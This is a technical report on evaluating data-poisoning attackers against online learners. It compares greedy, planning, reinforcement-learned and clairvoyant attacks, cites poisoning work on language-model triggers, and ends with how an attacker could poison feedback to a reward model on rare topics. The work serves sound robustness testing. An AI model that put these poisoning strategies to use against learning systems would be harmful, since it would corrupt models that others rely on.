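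A correct clairvoyant optimum can also make realistic attackers look weak. In the earlier example with two possible next inputs, the average cost was 0.50 with no attack, 0.40 with the best action without foresight and 0.33 with foresight. The best possible realistic attacker therefore scores only 0.6 (calculated here). *Lookahead-Bounded Q-Learning* (2020) describes a remedy from operations research that penalises the clairvoyant decision-maker for using future information. *Information Relaxations and Dynamic Zero-Sum Games* (2014) gives the version for costs, which simulates many futures, minimises cost plus penalty on each one with hindsight, and averages the results.

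In the example, a suitable penalty is the next step's nefarious cost averaged over both possible inputs, minus its actual value. This penalty averages zero for an attacker that cannot see the next input. With it, the clairvoyant attacker's best average cost rises from 0.33 to 0.40, and the best realistic attacker scores 1 (figures calculated for this report).

The score is unstable when the gap is small. At C = 100 with single samples, the gap is about 0.015, so an error of 0.003 in one attacker's cost shifts its score by 20 percentage points (calculated here). The tester should average costs over streams before dividing, because individual streams may have a gap near zero, and should always report the raw costs beside the score.

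### Counting the computation

Attacks that run the same number of iterations can use different amounts of computation, because some restart themselves or tune settings internally. Cinà and colleagues instead count every forward pass, which computes a prediction, and every backward pass, which computes a gradient. Updating the online learner on one example takes one of each. The table, which is this report's own analysis, counts passes for label attackers in the same way.

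| Attacker | One-off work before the attack | Work at each step | Effect of a longer stream | Effect of a larger model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | None | None | None |
| Constant | Simulated streams for each candidate action | Blend the labels | Negligible | Tuning grows in proportion |
| Greedy | Simulated attacks for each future weight | Two updates, plus predictions on the buffer for each candidate action | Total grows in proportion | Each step grows in proportion |
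| Planning | Little or none | Repeated passes through all h planned steps | Total grows in proportion | At least in proportion, often faster |
| Reinforcement-learned | Many training episodes | One evaluation of the policy | Small growth | Slower simulation, and a larger policy if it reads all parameters |
| Clairvoyant | One optimisation over the whole stream | Apply the stored action | More unknowns in that optimisation | Unknown parameters at every step, soon impractical |

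Tuning can take as much computation as the attack itself. Suppose a tester tunes on ten simulated streams of 1,000 single samples. For a linear learner, the constant attacker needs three runs on each stream, or 60,000 passes. A greedy attacker that tries ten values of the future weight, with 51 candidate actions and a buffer of 1,000 inputs, needs about 5.1 billion passes, as many as it needs to attack a stream of 100,000 samples. Against a linear learner, three candidate actions are enough to determine the parabola, which reduces the greedy attacker's passes by a factor of 17. All these figures were calculated for this report.

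An "equal tuning budget" could therefore mean equal numbers of settings or equal computation, so the tester should state both figures. *Pick Your Poison* (2026), on implanting hidden triggers in language models, reports that selecting poison on one small benchmark took about 76 GPU-hours. It also warns that tests with unoptimised attacks can drastically underestimate vulnerability, so saving computation on the baselines can make the results misleading.

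The ranking of attackers can also change as the computing budget grows. Scionis and colleagues compared their combinations of attacks with AutoAttack, a standard set. For one measure of perturbation size, their combinations did at least as well as AutoAttack on 8 of 13 defences with 4,000 passes per input, and on all 13 with 12,000. For online attackers, the tester should also report the time per step.

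### Failures and their signs

Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, proposed six automatic checks for attacks whose optimisation has gone wrong. The list below serves the same purpose for online label attackers.

| Failure | Sign | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Untuned future weight | The greedy attacker barely improves on no attack, or the best weight lies at the edge of the search range | Search from a tenth of D/η to ten times D/η |
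| Undertrained policy | The cost is still falling when training ends, or training runs differ widely | Train longer, and test the set-up on a linear learner first |
| Clipped action range | Many actions sit exactly at a limit | Report their share, and give all attackers the same limits |
| Tuning on test data | The attacker does much worse on new streams | Repeat the tuning with separate samples and seeds |
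| Realistic attacker beats the clairvoyant one | The share closed exceeds 1 on the cost that the clairvoyant attacker minimises | Compare streams, limits and objectives, then restart the solver from the better actions |
| Faulty learner or label code | A linear learner under a constant action a does not settle at d = a | Correct the code before running any comparison |

Clipping is easy to miss because it varies over an attack. In the one-dimensional example with C = 0.1, about 58 per cent of the greedy attacker's first actions would exceed an upper limit of 3, and about 75 per cent would exceed a limit of 1. In the steady state, about 8 per cent would exceed 1 (calculated here). Margiotta and colleagues allowed actions from −2 to 3 against their linear learner and perceptron, but only from 0 to 1 against their neural network. The limits may therefore explain some of the differences between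 those architectures.

Choosing the best policy from a training run can also bias the result. For their comparison, Margiotta and colleagues used the TD3 agents that performed best during training. If 20 saved policies are equally good and their measured costs differ only by normally distributed noise, the lowest measurement will on average be about 1.9 standard deviations below the true cost (calculated here). The tester can avoid this bias by choosing the policy on tuning streams and then measuring its cost on new ones.

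## What the published comparisons found, and why they disagree about greedy attacks

Two papers tested several kinds of attacker against the same online learners and compared them with a clairvoyant attacker. The greedy attacker did little better than no attack in Zhang and colleagues' 2019 experiments, but nearly as well as the clairvoyant attacker in Margiotta and colleagues' 2023 experiments. These results are compatible because the two greedy attackers minimise different quantities.

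### 2019: greedy barely beats no attack

The synthetic task used soft k-means, a clustering method that keeps a fixed number of centres and moves them towards each new point, with the nearest centre moving most. Clustering has no labels, so the attacker moved the points themselves. Its goal was to push the two centres further apart, while the clean data moved them closer together. The last column, calculated for this report, shows how much of the gap between the no-attack result and the clairvoyant attacker's result each attacker closed.

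| Attacker | Cumulative cost | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 3,643 | 0 |
| Greedy | 3,372 | 11% |
| Planning | 1,265 | 99.6% |
| Reinforcement-learned (DDPG) | 1,267 | 99.5% |
| Clairvoyant | 1,256 | 100% |

The planning attacker does not know which points will arrive, but it counts the later effects of each action, and its cost was 2,107 lower than the greedy attacker's. The clairvoyant attacker, which also knows the actual points, lowered the cost by only another 9. Nearly all of the improvement therefore came from weighting later costs properly. The planning and DDPG attackers differ by less than 0.1 per cent of the gap, which is too little to rank them.

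The comparison had no constant attacker, which might have done very well. If a single centre moves a fraction η of the way towards each point, and the attacker's penalty is the square of the distance by which it shifts a point, the centre follows the same equations as the linear learner with very large batches, apart from the randomness of the points. At small learning rates, the best shift then hardly depends on the point (both results worked out here). Against that linear learner, the tuned constant label attacker closes 99 per cent of the gap even on the discounted total (calculated here). An attacker that pushed every point outwards by a fixed distance might therefore have come close to the planning attacker without reading the centres.

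Zhang and colleagues then ran ten tasks on real data, five with logistic regression and five with clustering, each for 300 steps. They concluded that their planning and reinforcement-learned attacks were near-optimal in both supervised and unsupervised learning, except in tasks with a planning horizon of only 20 steps, where the planning attacker performed between the greedy and clairvoyant attackers.

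The real-data results do not isolate the effect of the horizon, because Zhang and colleagues shortened it only on the three logistic regression tasks with the most features. Running one of the other seven tasks at both horizon lengths would show how much of the shortfall the horizon caused.

### 2023: greedy comes close to clairvoyant

Margiotta and colleagues attacked a linear learner, a perceptron and a two-layer network on synthetic data, changing only the labels. All three learners had finished training on clean labels before the attack began. The constant attacker was the least effective of the active attackers. The greedy attacker was almost as effective as the clairvoyant one against the linear learner and the perceptron.

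For the one-dimensional linear learner with single samples, C = 1 and η = 0.02, the theory implies that the greedy attacker closes at least 97 per cent of the gap (calculated here). The constant attacker's last place depends on the batch size. At C = 1 and small learning rates, it closes 67 per cent of the gap on single samples but 92 per cent on batches of ten (calculated here). With even larger batches, a tester might be unable to distinguish the constant attacker from the greedy one.

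The evidence is weaker for the other two learners. The two-layer network had no clairvoyant run, so although the greedy attack beat the constant one, we can't tell how close the greedy attack came to the best possible. On the perceptron, the greedy attack came just behind the clairvoyant one, but the solver may have found only a local optimum for the clairvoyant attack.

Margiotta and colleagues also ran greedy attacks on image classifiers trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10. The classifiers were logistic regression, LeNet (a small early convolutional network), and two deeper networks, VGG11 and ResNet18. As the linear theory predicted, accuracy collapsed once the attack was strong enough, and greedy attacks were more effective when the data arrived in small batches.

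The batch-size effect probably has a somewhat different cause on real images. If the target swaps two class labels, the gap between clean and target label is the same for every image, so the attacker cannot gain by waiting for large gaps, but it can still gain if some images move the learner further than others. Suppose the standard deviation of an image's effect on the learner is half the mean effect, and the learner moves along a single line. With single images, a greedy attacker can then make accuracy collapse at a cost of action 25 per cent higher than a constant attacker can. With batches of ten, the difference is only 2.5 per cent (both figures calculated here). A tester can estimate the spread in effects before attacking by updating a copy of the learner on one image at a time.

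The image experiments found the same accuracy collapse and batch-size effect in much larger learners. They are good evidence that a greedy attack can ruin a deep classifier, but because they had no clairvoyant benchmark, they don't show whether a planning attacker could do the same with smaller label changes.

### Two attackers with the same name

Zhang and colleagues define the greedy action as the one that minimises the current running cost. In their formula for logistic regression, as written, the nefarious part of that cost depends on the parameters before the update. The best greedy action is therefore to leave the example unchanged, as in the label model, which makes the greedy attacker the same as no attack in those tasks. In the clustering task, the greedy attacker had a lower cost than no attack, so its cost function there must have included at least the action's immediate effect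 on the centres (inferred here).

The greedy attacker of Margiotta and colleagues also looks only one step ahead, but it uses a tuned future weight in place of the costs at all later steps.

The table shows the share of the gap that each attacker closes in the steady state under both definitions, for the same linear learner with C = 1, a relaxation time of 50 steps and small learning rates. All values were calculated for this report.

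| Attacker | Single samples | Very large batches |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy, current cost only | 0 | 0 |
| Greedy, next cost with a weight of 1 | 15% | 8% |
| Best constant action | 67% | 100% |
| Greedy, next cost with a weight of 50 | 100% | 100% |

Changing the future weight while keeping the learner, the stream and the score fixed reproduces both published findings. The 11 per cent from the clustering task falls between the two figures for a weight of 1. That match is partly luck, since the tasks and the costs differ, but it shows that the future weight alone can explain a failure of this size.

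The size of the failure also depends on how heavily the attacker penalises label changes (C). With a weight of 1 and single samples, the greedy attacker closes 15 per cent of the gap at C = 1, 62 per cent at C = 0.1 and 98 per cent at C = 0.01. With very large batches, the figures are 8, 33 and 89 per cent (all calculated here). If the penalty is low enough, the attacker makes large changes even when it considers only the next step. A tester who tried only a very low C could therefore conclude that an untuned greedy attacker works well, and miss its failure at higher values.

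### Do the other differences matter?

The papers differ in at least three other ways. In the 2019 paper, the attackers altered inputs, the score covered the whole attack, and the learners in the real-data tasks started from random parameters. In the 2023 paper, the attackers altered labels, the score covered only the steady state, and the learners had already finished training.

The planning attacker faced the same 2019 conditions in the clustering task and closed 99.6 per cent of the gap, so none of those conditions made the attack itself difficult. They can explain the disagreement only if they harm one-step attackers in particular. The next table tests this for the score and the starting point, using the linear learner with very large batches, C = 1 and a relaxation time of 50 steps. The discounted totals use Zhang and colleagues' discount factor of 0.99 and assume an endless attack. In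 the last row, the learner starts on the far side of the clean function, twice as far from the target as a trained learner would be. All entries were calculated for this report.

| Starting point and score | Greedy, weight of 1 | Greedy, tuned weight |
|---|---|---|
| Trained learner, steady state | 8% | 100% |
| Trained learner, discounted total | 9% | over 99% |
| Learner beyond the clean function, discounted total | 10% | 97% |

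The tuned weight is 50 in the first row and 30 in the other two. It is lower for the discounted totals partly because later costs count for less and partly because a weight of 50 overshoots at the start. Keeping the weight at 50 would close only 83 per cent of the gap in the second row (calculated here). The way the attack is scored therefore affects a greedy attacker, but far less than leaving out the weight does.

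The effect of poisoning inputs rather than labels is harder to determine. For the single cluster centre described earlier, the choice makes practically no difference, because shifting points by a fixed distance leads to the same equations as shifting labels. For logistic regression, altering an input changes both the prediction and the direction of the update, which gives the attacker options that a label attacker lacks. Neither paper tested whether some of these options succeed only after several coordinated steps, in which case a one-step attacker could miss them even with a well-tuned weight.

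The missing weight is therefore enough to explain the poor result in 2019, while neither the score nor the starting point is enough in the linear model. The published experiments cannot confirm this for other learners, because everything changed at once between the two papers.

### The experiment that would settle it

The most informative single test would repeat the 2019 clustering task, adding a greedy attacker that multiplies the next nefarious cost by a tuned weight. If the weight explains the disagreement, the greedy attack's cumulative cost should fall from 3,372 to near the planning attacker's 1,265. If it stayed near 3,372, the cause would have to be something about attacks on inputs or about clustering.

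A fuller version would vary the three other differences independently:

1. Choose a learner for which the solver can find the true clairvoyant optimum, at least when the attacker changes labels. The linear learner qualifies.
2. Let the attacker alter either inputs or labels, start from either random or trained parameters, and score either the whole attack or the steady state. This gives eight combinations.
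3. In each combination, run no attack, the best constant action, greedy attackers with a weight of 1 and with a tuned weight, planning attackers with horizons of 20 and 80, and the clairvoyant attacker, all on the same streams.
4. Repeat at several costs of action, because the untuned greedy attacker looks much better when changes are cheap.

If only the weight matters, the tuned greedy attacker should close nearly all of the gap in all eight combinations, and the untuned one should fall well short in each unless the penalty for changes is small. If the tuned attacker does well when attacking labels but badly when attacking inputs, the 2023 result is specific to label poisoning. With 20 streams for each combination, seven attackers and three penalty levels, the test needs 3,360 runs (calculated here). Label attacks on a linear learner need little computation because most of the attackers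 have formulas, so the input attacks would take most of the computing time.

The tester should then repeat the comparison on a two-layer network, replacing the clairvoyant attacker with the best attack found. No formula gives the future weight for a network, so it must be tuned. The repeated comparison would show whether a single tuned value is still adequate when different parts of the network forget at different speeds.

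### Recent tests of greedy attacks against an upper limit

The most thorough recent check on a greedy poisoning attack comes from a static setting, where the model trains on a fixed dataset. Sato, Aumüller and Matsui (2026) studied learned indexes in *Mathematical Foundations of Poisoning Attacks on Linear Regression over Cumulative Distribution Functions*. These database indexes use a model to predict where a key lies in a sorted list, then correct the prediction with a local search. The attacker adds keys to the list to increase the model's squared error. The greedy attack adds them one at a time, each where it raises the error most.

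Earlier work had assumed that the greedy attack was optimal. Sato and colleagues proved that it is optimal when the attacker adds one key, but gave counterexamples for more than one. In one counterexample, the list holds the keys 2, 11, 13, 19, 32, 36 and 39, and the attacker may add two. The greedy attack adds 12 and then 10, which raises the mean squared error from 0.13 to 0.56. Adding the best pair, 37 and 38, raises it to 0.60 (errors calculated for this report). The best first key, 12, is not in the best pair, so an attacker that never reconsiders its first choice cannot find that pair.

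To measure the shortfall on longer lists, Sato and colleagues computed an upper limit on the error that any choice of keys could cause. The model fits its line after the attacker has added the keys, so its error cannot exceed that of any line fixed in advance. If the slope is fixed and the attacker may add the same key more than once, the worst keys are easy to find. The lowest worst-case error over all slopes is then a valid limit. Fixing the line in advance and allowing repeated keys both favour the attacker, so the limit can be higher than the largest error an attacker could actually cause.

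With 1,000 legitimate keys, the greedy attack's error averaged 97 per cent of the limit and was never below 80 per cent. In tests that varied the number of keys, the lowest ratio was 64 per cent. With 50 keys and at most five additions, Sato and colleagues could compute the true optimum, and the greedy attack always reached at least 93.3 per cent of it. The shortfall on longer lists is not just due to a loose limit, because an attack that places its keys in up to three blocks caused as much as 1.16 times the greedy attack's error on some datasets. A fast version of that attack took about 20 times as long to compute as the greedy attack.

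These ratios somewhat overstate how well the greedy attack does, because they include errors the model makes even without an attack. In the seven-key example, the greedy attack reaches 93 per cent of the best attack's total error but only 91 per cent of the increase in error it causes (calculated here). The gap between the two percentages would be larger if the model already fitted the list poorly.

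The study does not show that an untuned greedy attacker would do well on a stream. In the static task, the model refits to the whole list after each addition, so the attacker sees the full effect of a key at once and needs no weight on future effects. The greedy attacker's error there is misjudging how the additions combine. Against an online learner, it can also misjudge how long the effect of each action lasts, and this second error explains why the 2019 and 2023 results differ.

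Recent tests on models that train step by step give less precise evidence. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi's ranking of label flips is optimal only within a round, and they left finding the best attack over all of training to future work. Bose and colleagues computed an upper limit on the damage to online learners, but the gap between that limit and the damage from their simple attacks doesn't measure how much more damage was possible.

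Neither study provides direct evidence about the future weight, because neither attacker incurs a penalty for its changes. The founding papers disagree only when an attacker must weigh an immediate penalty against later benefits.

### What remains untested

Both comparisons scored attackers on damage spread over many steps. *Accumulative Poisoning Attacks on Real-time Data* (Pang, Yang and colleagues, 2021) showed that greedy attacks can fall short when the goal is instead a sudden failure later. A ranking based on average damage is therefore of little use for judging this kind of threat.

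No published test compares these attackers on a defended learner, and a defence could well change their order. At C = 1 with single samples, the greedy attacker brings an undefended linear learner to d = 0.75 and the constant attacker to 0.50. If a perfect filter discards every sample whose action exceeds 1, the constant attacker is unaffected, but the greedy attacker loses its most effective samples and reaches only about 0.53. A greedy attacker that knows about the filter and caps its actions at 1 reaches about 0.68 (calculated here). Testing the filter against an attacker that ignores it would therefore considerably overstate the filter's effectiveness.

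Nwokoye and colleagues tested a defence on streaming classifiers in 2026, but only against random label flips and random noise in the inputs. For each training batch, the defence generates an extra sample with the same attack and trains on both. When the attacker had flipped every label, the label-flip version of this defence raised the accuracy of one ensemble, Streaming Random Patches, from 0.055 to 0.906. On clean labels, it lowered the ensemble's accuracy from 0.936 to 0.112. In a two-class task, flipping a wrong label makes it right, which may be why the defence did best under the heaviest attack (inferred here). A defence that works only when nearly all labels are wrong would be useless in practice, so we can't tell from these results how a properly defended learner would fare against a greedy or planning attacker.

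Both direct comparisons used samples drawn independently from a fixed distribution, so the finding that knowing the future stream gives an attacker almost no advantage may not hold when samples are correlated. On correlated streams, a planning attacker would need a model of how the stream changes, and nobody has compared such an attacker with a greedy one.

Falling learning rates are another gap in the comparisons. Wang and Chaudhuri found that online learners with rapidly decaying rates are more susceptible to attack, but they did not test a greedy attacker that is penalized for its changes. As the learning rate falls, the effect of each update fades more slowly, so the weight a greedy attacker should give the future grows (derived in this report). A weight tuned at the start would become too small, making the attacker increasingly overcautious.

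The largest gap concerns large models updated from user feedback. The closest test is the reward model of Bose and colleagues, which is a linear function of features from a pretrained language model. They name deep learning from human feedback as future work. The linear theory suggests that an attacker with a small share of the feedback would achieve little. An attacker that controls one label in a thousand, and chooses a separate action for each, would move the learner about 0.3 per cent of the way to the target at C = 1 (calculated here). But that figure assumes the target differs from the clean function on typical inputs, where honest feedback pulls the learner back. If the target concerns a rare topic on which few honest users give feedback, the attacker may control most of the relevant labels. No published comparison covers that case.
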